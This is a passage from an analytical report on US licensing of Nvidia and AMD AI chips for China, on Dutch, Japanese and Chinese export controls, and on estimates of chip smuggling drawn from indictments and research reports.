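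Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, thought BIS had approved the licences "with little scrutiny". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, disagreed, because BIS seemed to have approved only about one in four. The numbers don't show who is right. BIS cut Alibaba's request from about 950,000 chips to 75,000, so it did limit volumes. But at least six of its approvals were for exactly 75,000 chips, to very different kinds of companies, which suggests a standard cap more than a separate judgement about each buyer.

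### Requested, approved, denied, pending and shipped

Rasgon's figure of one in four is the number of chips approved divided by the number requested, or 25.5 percent. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of applications that BIS approved, or the share of its decisions that favoured the exporter.

The number of chips requested is a poor measure of demand, because a company that expects BIS to cut its order has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Alibaba requested more than a quarter of all the chips, and without it the share of requested chips that BIS approved rises to 32 percent. If Alibaba filed a single application, a count of applications would include it as approved, even though BIS approved only 8 percent of the chips it requested.

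The total may also count some chips twice. Business Today reports that BIS granted Tencent's requests in full, but according to J News Network, Nvidia applied on 19 December to send Tencent 445,000 H200s. BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent from both sellers, so the two reports cannot refer to the same applications. Nvidia filed the December application before BIS published the new certifications, and may have withdrawn it and filed a smaller one. If BIS included both applications in its total, the true approval rate was higher than 25.5 percent.

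The remaining 2,564,292 chips did not all have the same status. BIS may have denied some applications, returned others, reduced the quantity in those it approved, or still been considering some on 11 May. The committee's announcement did not separate these groups, but the approval rate depends heavily on how many chips were in each. If BIS denied all of these chips, it approved 25.5 percent of the chips it decided on. If half were still pending and it denied the rest, the figure would be 41 percent.

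A large backlog is plausible. Tom's Hardware, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that BIS had lost 101 employees, 19 percent of its staff, and that chip companies were waiting months for approvals.

An approved licence lets a supplier sell chips but doesn't mean a customer has ordered them. DiDi's two suppliers together have permission to sell it almost 100,000 chips, but DiDi could buy from only one or from neither. BIS marked the licences in its May summary "approved, not shipped". Adding the 879,868 chips to China's stock of computing power therefore means counting chips that had not left the United States when BIS compiled the number.

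### Why approval rates mislead

Applying for a licence takes time and money, so a company that expects BIS to refuse may not apply. The approval rate therefore leaves out sales that the policy discouraged before anyone applied.

Suppose companies want to make 100 sales to China, 20 of them low-risk and 80 high-risk. Under a strict policy, BIS approves three-quarters of the low-risk sales and none of the high-risk ones. Companies know this and apply only for the low-risk sales. BIS then loosens the policy to approve every low-risk sale and a quarter of the high-risk ones, and companies apply for all 100.

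| | Strict policy | Looser policy |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20 | 100 |
| Low-risk sales approved | 15 | 20 |
| High-risk sales approved | 0 | 20 |
| Approval rate | 75% | 40% |
| Share of all desired sales approved | 15% | 40% |

BIS has become more lenient towards both kinds of sale, but its approval rate has fallen from 75 to 40 percent. A critic of the strict policy could cite the earlier rate as evidence that BIS approved nearly everything, while a defender of the looser policy could cite the later one as evidence that BIS was being careful.

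In the January rule, BIS estimated that the change would bring in about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review than under a presumption of denial. A year earlier, probably nobody would have applied to export some of the 2.6 million chips that BIS had not approved by May. Rasgon is right that BIS was not approving everything, but a low approval rate just after rules are loosened is weak evidence of strict review.

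In 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release totals for licence decisions on sales to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker. BIS had blacklisted both companies. In the committee's *McCaul Brings Transparency to Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies*, Representative Michael McCaul, then its senior Republican, welcomed the totals as "concrete statistics" for a debate that had relied on rhetoric and anecdotes.

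Such totals can show that BIS was still licensing sales to a blacklisted company, which many people outside the trade had not realised. They reveal much less about how strictly BIS judged those sales. A supplier of ordinary office equipment might well have applied to sell to Huawei, while a supplier of advanced chip technology might not have applied because it expected a refusal. A high approval rate could then reflect harmless applications more than lenient officials. The 2026 records are more useful because they name buyers, sellers and quantities, so a critic can ask why BIS granted a particular approval.

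To measure a policy's effect, an analyst would need to know which sales companies considered and dropped. Sales teams and customers may know some of this, but BIS does not. The analyst could partly make up for this by comparing similar products before and after a policy change, or by tracking the number of applications as well as the approval rate. In the example above, the rise from 20 applications to 100 is better evidence of what happened than the fall in the approval rate.

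### What earlier reports got right

The records allow a fairly direct check on press reports. In May, Reuters' *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms* cited three unnamed people who said Commerce had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy the H200. Two of them said each customer could buy up to 75,000 chips, and none of the three knew of any deliveries.

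Reuters was right about Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the absence of deliveries, and the 75,000-chip limit, which did not appear in the published rule. The quantities in the records match that limit. Tencent and ByteDance each had approval for 150,000 chips, half from Nvidia and half from AMD, so the limit seems to have applied to each seller's supplies to a customer, not to the customer's total.

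In May, Reuters missed AMD, which had approval for at least 225,000 chips, more than a quarter of the total. A reader who multiplied Reuters' ten customers by 75,000 would have estimated 750,000 chips, only 15 percent below the real total. The estimate would have been close only by luck, because it overestimated Nvidia's approvals, which came to at most about 655,000, and left out AMD's.

In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. That figure matches neither the 75,000 from each seller nor the 150,000 that Tencent and ByteDance had in total. BIS may have changed the terms after May, or the source may have been wrong.

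In July, Reuters named a ZTE subsidiary as cleared for Nvidia chips and a Kingsoft subsidiary as cleared for AMD chips, but the main press accounts of the May records name neither as an approved buyer. Reuters described them as among the latest companies to get approval, so BIS may have cleared them after 11 May. If so, the total number of approved chips had passed 879,868 by the summer.

Officials' statements about shipments were consistent with the records, but they left out the scale of the approvals. David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, testified that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported in February. Lutnick told senators in April that Beijing had not yet let Chinese companies buy the chips. On 5 May Senator Chris Coons asked him how many had been licensed and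 how many shipped, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). BIS compiled its summary six days later, so it could have given Coons at least the number licensed, but the public did not get that number until November.

Kessler told the House committee on 14 July that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". The South China Morning Post quotes him as including chips equivalent to the H200, so his answer also covered AMD. Shepardson and Freifeld report that BIS had by then given Congress a confidential list of applications and their status. The committee could therefore compare Kessler's answer with the approvals, but the public was not told that BIS had approved at least 880,000 chips.

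### How many chips reached China

Much of the delay after May came from Beijing. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported in July that Chinese officials planned to let leading AI companies buy a limited number of the chips, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. That would be less than a quarter of what BIS had approved by May. Chinese companies had to tell their government how many chips they wanted and why. Buyers therefore needed Beijing's permission as well as a BIS licence.

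Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of what followed. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Hopper is the generation of chips that includes the H200. These licensed sales made up 2.2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

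News reports disagree about what this revenue covers. Business Today treats the $2.4 billion as revenue from the H200. Financial Express points out that Nvidia gave no figure for the H200 alone, and the older H20 is also a Hopper chip. Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, or roughly $11 billion. That is compatible with Kress's figure, which covered only licensed Hopper products for data centres. The larger figure could include gaming chips, networking equipment, or products that Chinese customers bought for use elsewhere. Treating the $11 billion as sales of licensed AI chips would overstate those sales more than fourfold.

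Converting the $2.4 billion into a number of chips requires an assumed price. At $12,000 each, the price IFP used for the weaker H20, the money would buy 200,000 chips. The H200 probably costs more, and at an illustrative $25,000 each the money would buy 96,000. Sales in the previous quarter were smaller. Business Today put them at less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue, which fits Kessler's description in July.

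Those estimates are hard to reconcile with a Financial Express report, citing Reuters, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. According to the same report, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Even at $12,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $7.2 billion, three times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales for the quarter. They would also make up more than 90 percent of the Nvidia chips BIS had approved by May. Nvidia may not yet have counted chips in storage as sold, or the 600,000 figure may include chips on order. Until someone explains the difference, the figure of 10,000 chips per company fits Nvidia's accounts better.

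Whether a chip in Hong Kong has "reached China" depends on whose rules are applied. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip held there has reached the country for which BIS licensed it, but a Chinese official would count it as not yet imported. James reports that most of each company's American allowance has to stay outside the mainland.

Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why. Beijing's restrictions, political pressure in Washington or a change in the licence terms could each have caused the halt in shipments.

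### The missing conditions

Nvidia's defence of the approvals relies on "strict conditions", but none of the press accounts of the records quotes one. The only term that outsiders have reconstructed with much confidence is the cap of 75,000, which limits quantity but would not stop a buyer from passing chips to someone else. A condition requiring regular inspections or reports on the chips' location would address that risk, and critics of the approvals would have to take it into account. If the conditions only repeat the certifications in the January rule, the critics have a stronger case.

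There is some evidence that unpublished terms affected sales. One of Reuters' sources said in May that Chinese companies had pulled back partly because of a change on the American side, though it was unclear what had changed. It could have been a new condition, a new fee or a delay in processing.

The records also do not cover deliveries after 11 May. BIS could ask the Census Bureau for the number of chips shipped under each licence, but the committee's release did not include such a count.

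## Unpublished controls in China, the Netherlands and Japan

Beijing has not published the terms on which it lets Chinese companies import the H200, and the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports under an arrangement only partly known to outsiders. The available evidence differs by country. Dutch ministers explain their policy in public letters to parliament, while Chinese officials can summon a company and tell it what to do.

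### The three-country understanding of 2023

In October 2022 the United States stopped its own companies from selling China the equipment for making advanced chips. Dutch and Japanese companies could have developed replacements for some of that equipment. They also dominated the market for lithography machines, which use light to print a chip's pattern on a silicon wafer. On 27 January 2023, Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported, citing unnamed people, that both countries had agreed to restrict such exports and that nobody planned to announce the agreement. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, said the same day that he doubted any result would be "very visible", according to Euronews (2023). He said the government's communications with ASML, the Dutch company that leads the lithography market, were also private.

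The next day ASML (2023) told investors that "it is our understanding" that governments had made steps towards an agreement. In February it said the terms "remain confidential for now", Export Compliance Daily reported. These statements give little indication of whether ASML knew the terms and kept them to itself or knew little more than the newspapers did.

In December 2022, after a Dutch newspaper reported an agreement, two members of the Dutch parliament asked the government what it had agreed to. In their published reply, *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma*, ministers Schreinemacher and Hoekstra (2022) refused to discuss confidential talks with partner countries and wrote that no policy change was at issue at that moment. This did not rule out an agreement to change policy later. The ministers also mentioned a confidential briefing they had given parliament on 8 December, so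 some members probably knew more than they could say in public.

The most careful early reconstruction of the deal's terms is *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS worked from the machines that only Dutch and Japanese companies could supply, the goals the United States had revealed in its own October rules, and the powers Dutch ministers already had. The paper reports that some officials preferred the word "understanding" to "deal" because they still had to settle some details.

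CSIS then considered the five main types of lithography. The Dutch had refused to license the most advanced type, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), for China since 2019. The oldest type dates from the 1980s and is no use for advanced chips. Of the three types in between, CSIS thought the deal most likely restricted only the most capable, argon fluoride immersion. A US national commission on AI had recommended in 2021 that the three countries deny China both EUV and immersion machines, and a Chinese company was already marketing machines of the two weaker types. Sources with knowledge of the deal also confirmed to CSIS that it covered advanced lithography and barred Dutch and Japanese companies from replacing the American tools.

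The first official text that could be used to check this was a letter of 8 March 2023 from the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). She announced licence requirements for "the most advanced" immersion machines and for some deposition tools, which add thin layers of material to a wafer. She did not mention the United States, Japan or China, but wrote that talks with international partners had also shown the need for the new measures.

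CSIS had expected Dutch ministers to use Article 4 of the EU's export regulation, which concerns weapons of mass destruction, and had suggested that Washington stressed Chinese nuclear weapons research partly to remind the Dutch of that power. Schreinemacher instead cited Articles 9 and 10, which allow national controls for public security. The choice affected what outsiders could learn. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* points out that a government has to notify the European Commission when it uses Article 9 but not when it uses Article 4.

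The Dutch order itself appeared on 30 June in Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and it shows how ministers brought immersion machines under control. The existing international list covered machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, calculated as follows:

*smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture*

The aperture measures how much light the lens can gather, and K is a constant that regulators choose. An immersion machine uses light of 193 nanometres and has an aperture of about 1.35. With the international list's K of 0.35, the result is 50 nanometres, so the machine is not controlled. The Dutch order sets K at 0.25, which gives 36 nanometres for the same machine. A weaker "dry" machine with an aperture of 0.93 gives 52 nanometres and still needs no licence. The order adds a second test, which is whether the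 machine can align one layer of a chip with another to within 1.50 nanometres.

That second test exempted ASML's older immersion machines, so the Dutch controls covered less than CSIS had inferred. In October 2023 the United States restricted some of the older machines for a limited number of advanced Chinese factories. A year later, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the Netherlands took over the licensing of two of them, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. By then the controls were close to what CSIS had inferred. Only the text of the understanding could show whether the Dutch agreed to those controls in January 2023 and phased them in, or refused them at first and accepted them later.

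ASML predicted the Dutch rule more precisely than CSIS. On the day of the March letter, ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) said the company had no definition of "most advanced" but took it to mean the NXT:2000i and later models, a group it had already defined for investors. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) confirmed this interpretation in June. However, Schreinemacher had written that the government was working closely with companies on the measures. ASML may have guessed correctly, or officials may have based the rule on ASML's own category.

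Japan published its controls on 31 March 2023, as a list of 23 types of equipment that would need a licence from July, including lithography, deposition, etching and cleaning machines. The list applies to every destination, and the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". CSIS thought the Dutch and Japanese governments avoided naming China to make retaliation less likely. Equipment that appears on the Dutch, Japanese and American lists, such as certain deposition tools, probably featured in the understanding. But analysts can learn little from comparing the lists about how often Japan's trade ministry approves a sale to a Chinese factory.

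### Dutch licences for ASML's machines

The Dutch order is quite informative about procedure. The government expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. It can attach conditions to a licence, and can withdraw one if the exporter gave false information or broke the conditions, or if foreign or security policy requires it.

The order gives much less detail about which applications will succeed. Schreinemacher promised in her letter to judge each case against three goals: preventing undesirable uses such as military ones, avoiding long-term strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. An official could use the last goal to justify almost any decision, since a sale to China helps fund ASML's research and a refusal keeps the technology from competitors.

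CSIS had warned that the Dutch might move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change. ASML's statements suggest that something like this happened. On 1 September 2023, the day the order took effect, ASML said it had licences to ship the restricted machines to China until the end of the year but was unlikely to get any from January, according to TMTPost's *ASML*. On its January 2024 earnings call, quoted in Mint's *US-China tech war*, the company said it expected no licences that year for the NXT:2000 and later models in China. It estimated the cost at 10 to 15 percent of its equipment sales there. This is fairly strong evidence of a general policy, because officials judging each application separately would be unlikely to start refusing a whole class of machines on a single date.

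ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two models before January, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. ASML did not give the reason. The government probably relied on foreign or security policy, because ASML mentioned no false information or broken conditions, and investors would have wanted to know about either.

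In January 2025 Reuters reported that the Dutch government was omitting most of ASML's China sales from its figures on dual-use exports (goods with both civilian and military uses), so official data do not supply what ASML left out. The main claim is solid, because the foreign ministry confirmed it in writing. According to ThePrint's *Dutch government excludes most ASML sales to China* (2025), which carries the Reuters story, the ministry said it had to disclose licences for goods on the EU's list, such as EUV machines, but not for goods on the national list it had created in September 2023. It argued that readers could easily trace such figures to particular companies. The public data therefore omit the type of ASML machine that the Dutch sometimes license for China, although they cover EUV machines, which the Dutch do not license for China.

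The scale of the omission is less certain. The government told parliament that China bought €253 million of dual-use goods in 2023, making it the sixth-largest destination. Reuters calculated that China would have come first if the figures had included ASML's machines, but did not explain its calculation. ASML's total sales to China, more than $7 billion in 2024, overstate what is missing because they include older machines that needed no Dutch licence for some or all of that year. ITdaily's *Netherlands exempts ASML sales to China from export laws* is more seriously wrong, because ASML still had to apply for the licences that the government left out of its statistics.

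Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) announced a second extension of the national list the same month, covering what it called a very limited number of technologies. Unless the ministry has changed its reporting policy, it need not report the items it adds to this list.

The Netherlands and the United States now disagree over Dutch licensing. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on ASML's machines or face direct US enforcement. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government rejects the bill and prefers to keep deciding case by case. Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "far, far too far". Sjoerdsma was one of the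 two members who asked in 2022 what the government had secretly agreed to.

China provided 33 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion. This could mean that Dutch controls are weak, or that Chinese factories bought machines outside the controls. ASML's accounts don't show which, because the company does not break down its regional sales by type of machine. Figures on Dutch approvals and refusals would be better evidence.

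In June 2026, Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, which ASML denied, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Licence data would not show a machine that reached China without a licence.

### China's rare-earth licences

China mines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in products such as powerful magnets, and refines more than 90 percent of them. Its commerce ministry publishes its export controls on these and other critical minerals, and has suspended some of those controls during trade talks with the United States.

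| Published measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, first clause | Dual-use goods for American military users or uses | In force |
| December 2024, second clause | A ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027, though ordinary licensing still applies |
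| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force, with case-by-case licences |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some foreign products made with Chinese ones, and related technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

These suspensions are clearer about their scope and timing than BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a Chinese state media report, gives the exact clause the ministry suspended, the one it kept, and the dates.

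A headline about a "suspension" can mislead readers about what exporters may do. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April 2025 rules remain in force for the metals most important for magnets in electric vehicles and missiles. Officials still decide how much each exporter may ship, how long an application takes and what conditions apply. They can tighten the control by processing applications more slowly, without issuing a notice. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* describes the ministry's statement of 9 November as short and without further detail, so importers could not tell from it how many licences to expect.

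A factory waiting for terbium cannot easily tell whether the cause is a backlog, a political decision or a mistake in its supplier's paperwork. It could learn more by comparing its wait with those of other buyers. If American factories wait months while similar Korean ones wait weeks, a general backlog is a poor explanation. China's customs statistics allow a rougher comparison because they record exports by destination. However, they do not record applications to export, so a fall in exports could also mean that buyers had stocked up earlier.

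There is some evidence that Beijing uses the controls for bargaining. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, who pointed out that the latest extension ends at about the same time as the tariff truce. A Chinese trade researcher told Global Times that the suspension showed goodwill in the talks. Both were discussing the published suspensions. If officials also use individual licences this way, shipments to the United States should rise and fall with the negotiations more than with demand. Analysts could check this over several rounds of talks.

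### Beijing's instructions on Nvidia chips

China has no public rule restricting Nvidia chips. Beijing had in effect blocked sales of the H20 from about August 2025. In January 2026, in the same week that BIS loosened its policy on the H200, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the chip could not enter the country. Other officials summoned technology companies on 13 January and told them not to buy it unless necessary. *China’s customs agents are told Nvidia’s H200 chips not permitted*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, quotes one source calling this "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the ban was formal or temporary. Reuters could not establish whether it applied to existing orders, and the agencies involved did not respond.

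The instruction "not permitted" is stricter than "unless necessary", but the two are compatible if a company could get special permission. The Information reported at the time that officials might give it for purposes such as university research. In July it reported limited purchases for training models, and said officials wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for running them. James reported the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent, with Chinese officials approving imports case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story, reported in November that Beijing had still not approved imports in large volumes.

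The January reports may still be correct despite these deliveries, and Beijing may not have changed its policy. An instruction that exempts necessary purchases could allow a few thousand chips or a few hundred thousand, depending on what officials consider necessary.

The low number of shipments is also weaker evidence of Chinese controls than it first appears. Until BIS started approving licences, chips would have stayed out of China whatever Beijing wanted. By July, the lack of licences was a less convincing explanation, because BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips but few had arrived.

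Prices are more useful evidence. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $890,000, for a server with eight H200s. Reuters reported a price of $27,000 per chip in January, so eight would cost $216,000, or about $270,000 with the 25 percent American tariff. The rest of the server is unlikely to account for the remaining $620,000. If companies could freely import licensed chips, somebody would have done so and undercut these sellers.

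The price had also roughly tripled in a year, even though the United States had gone from barring H200 sales to licensing them. If American controls had been the only obstacle, the price should have fallen. Growing demand for AI or a crackdown on smuggling could explain part of the rise. But it is hard to explain why H200s would be stockpiled in Hong Kong, as reported, next to a market with such high prices, unless something is stopping them at the border. Only one anonymous person gave the price. Two gave the stockpile figure of 600,000 chips, which fits poorly with Nvidia's accounts, but even a much smaller stockpile would support the same conclusion.

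### Whether outsiders can evaluate an unwritten instruction

The same kinds of source are useful for different things in the three countries.

| Source | Netherlands | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official papers | Goals, legal basis and technical limits, but few licensing data | A list of equipment, with no target country | Dated notices on minerals, but nothing on Nvidia chips |
| Company statements | Models affected, and when licences would end | Sales to China, which can fall for many reasons | Nvidia's licensed sales, but not what officials told its customers |
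| Customs statistics | Value of machines exported, but not the model or licence | The same | Mineral exports by destination, but not refusals; no smuggled chips |
| Press leaks | That an agreement existed | The same | Nearly everything known about the chip instructions |

China is the hardest case because readers cannot check the leaks against a written text. When Bloomberg published Commerce's letter to Anthropic, readers could see which earlier accounts had been right. BIS must also confirm in writing any notice it gives by telephone. Chinese officials may have kept notes of the January meetings, but each company acted on what it heard, and the companies may have heard different things.

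Outsiders can still use deliveries, prices and orders for substitutes to judge whether an instruction exists and roughly how strongly it binds companies. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Companies under a general instruction to avoid American chips would be unlikely to place such orders, so either the instruction covers only certain products or the companies expect officials to make exceptions. Beijing could still stop the deliveries.

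It is much harder to tell whether the instruction is working, because officials have not stated its purpose. In January, Reuters' sources did not know whether Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chip makers, wanted leverage over Washington, or was still undecided. The $35 billion of orders would count as a failure if the aim was to end dependence on Nvidia, but not if it was to gain something in trade talks. If a company gets no chips while a rival gets 10,000, it also cannot prove that officials treated it unfairly, because there is no written standard to cite.

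Deliveries of licensed Hopper chips to China are an even poorer guide to Beijing's policy now that Nvidia has stopped shipping them, because low deliveries could reflect Nvidia's decision as much as Beijing's. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* links the halt to Beijing's import limits, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* also describes growing American scrutiny and a new Nvidia board committee on national security. The movement of chips already in Hong Kong would be a better guide. If they enter the mainland in large numbers, Beijing has relaxed its instruction, and if their owners sell them to buyers in other countries, it probably has not.

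## Estimating how many chips get past the controls

Nvidia's accounts and BIS's licence records cover only chips that moved with permission. BIS does not publish how many shipments it stops, how many cases it has open or how many end-use checks fail, so outsiders have to estimate diversion from whatever becomes public.

BIS may not know how many chips get past the controls either. Matt Borman, a senior BIS official until early 2025, said the agency lacked complete information on goods leaving third countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. BIS can read the electronic records that exporters file when chips leave the United States, but Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) found it unclear how systematically the agency checks them. A chip that goes lawfully to Malaysia and then on to China may leave no American record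 of the second shipment. BIS also has few people to look for such shipments. The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia.

### Which chips to count

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, separates chips by legal status. Public arguments about smuggling often add these chips together. The report measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100.

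| Where China's computing power comes from | Middle estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Foreign chips smuggled in | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

If diversion means a controlled chip entering China without permission, only the smuggled chips count. Adding the remote chips would bring the total to about 1.5 million, more than three times ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate.

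The lawful purchases include roughly 240,000 A800s and H800s, which Nvidia sold in China until BIS tightened its limits in 2023, and about 1.5 million H20s. These sales may have weakened the controls, but the published performance limits allowed them. Measuring in H100e also has a weakness, because the H20s count as only about 224,000 H100e even though an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running finished models.

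Press reports also do not always separate smuggling from remote use. Fortune (2025) covered a Malaysian inquiry into whether a Chinese company was getting around the controls. Its engineers had reportedly flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train models on Nvidia chips there. No chip entered China in that account, and American rules generally permitted such use until BIS restricted it in November 2026. The disputed sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries also need their own category, and an analyst has to check that the same chips are not counted again as rented capacity.

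### Adding up documented cases

The most cautious method is to list known cases, convert them to a common unit, remove duplicates and leave out attempts that failed. If every case is real, the sum is a lower bound.

C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit networks through public records, counted only chips it could find in documents. C4ADS (2026) identified 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes acquired between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS thinks these numbers are almost certainly far too low. That seems likely, since smugglers have a strong incentive to leave the chip's name out of the paperwork.

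Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing power, accepted weaker evidence and got a much larger total. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists twelve cases from indictments and investigative journalism, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, by the end of 2025. Two of the twelve cases account for nearly 90 percent of that total.

The larger of these, at about 141,000 H100e, concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that conspirators sent "massive quantities" on to China. But prosecutors give a figure for only part of the alleged diversion, at least $510 million of servers over a few weeks in April and May 2025. The other large case, at about 111,000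 H100e, concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch relies on Bloomberg's reporting that tens of thousands of chips seemed to be missing from the company's data centres, and allows that none of them may have gone to China.

A stricter count that includes only the $510 million and leaves out Megaspeed comes to roughly 57,000 H100e, a fifth of Epoch's sum. Epoch acknowledges that its sum is neither a lower nor an upper bound, but also says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. That is a little too confident, because its own model gives about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

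Cases can also overlap. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China between April and July 2025, and Supermicro servers were popular in that market. Some of those servers may be the ones in the indictment, so Epoch does not add the two figures.

### What court papers reveal, and how late

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a company in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles, for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes some of the evidence. The indictment cites a purchase order of about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100 chips, and a packing list for their shipment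 to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. Prosecutors also say that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024.

Anyone who saw only the packing list would have recorded a lawful sale to Malaysia. Connecting those servers to China required the email, and researchers, unlike investigators, cannot demand private emails.

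The purchase order also implies a price of about $281,000 per server, or $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. At that price, $300 million would buy some 8,500 H100s. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) note in *5G CATS* that the real number is uncertain because the servers also contained older A100s and two kinds of gaming chip.

CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers* dates the alleged conduct to 2023 and 2024, so the public learned of it about two years after much of it happened. Epoch could not have included it in its April count. Other cases have taken about as long to become public.

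| Case | Alleged conduct | Charges became public | Amount in the charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people in the Los Angeles area | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | Epoch counts about 1,600 H100s |
| Supermicro servers | 2024 to 2025 | March 2026 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted |
| Planned route through Thailand | From mid-2023 | 2026 | "Millions of dollars" of chips sought |
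| Earthmade | 2023 to 2024 | October 2026 | More than $300 million |

The Thailand case does not belong in a total of completed smuggling, because the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that the defendants *sought* chips to ship illegally, which can be a crime even if no chips reach China. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* gives the starting date.

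Officials often know about a scheme well before the public does. Epoch notes that BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before prosecutors unsealed the indictment. The public count for the most recent year may therefore be low only because investigators have not finished.

Indictments can also show how the people involved viewed the risk. Fortune (2026) quotes messages from the Supermicro case. In August 2025, a broker sent one of the company's founders a link about arrests for chip smuggling. The founder replied with sobbing emojis and, according to prosecutors, kept working on the scheme. Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators prepared non-working copies of servers for a Commerce Department inspection. If so, a count of end-use checks that found nothing wrong would be weaker evidence against diversion than it seems, even if BIS published one.

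Nearly all of this is allegation, and the defendants are presumed innocent. Epoch's table has some firmer numbers, such as 1,776 H100s from a company called Hao Global, a figure Epoch takes from a plea agreement. The cases with firmer numbers are mostly small.

### Dividing by an assumed detection rate

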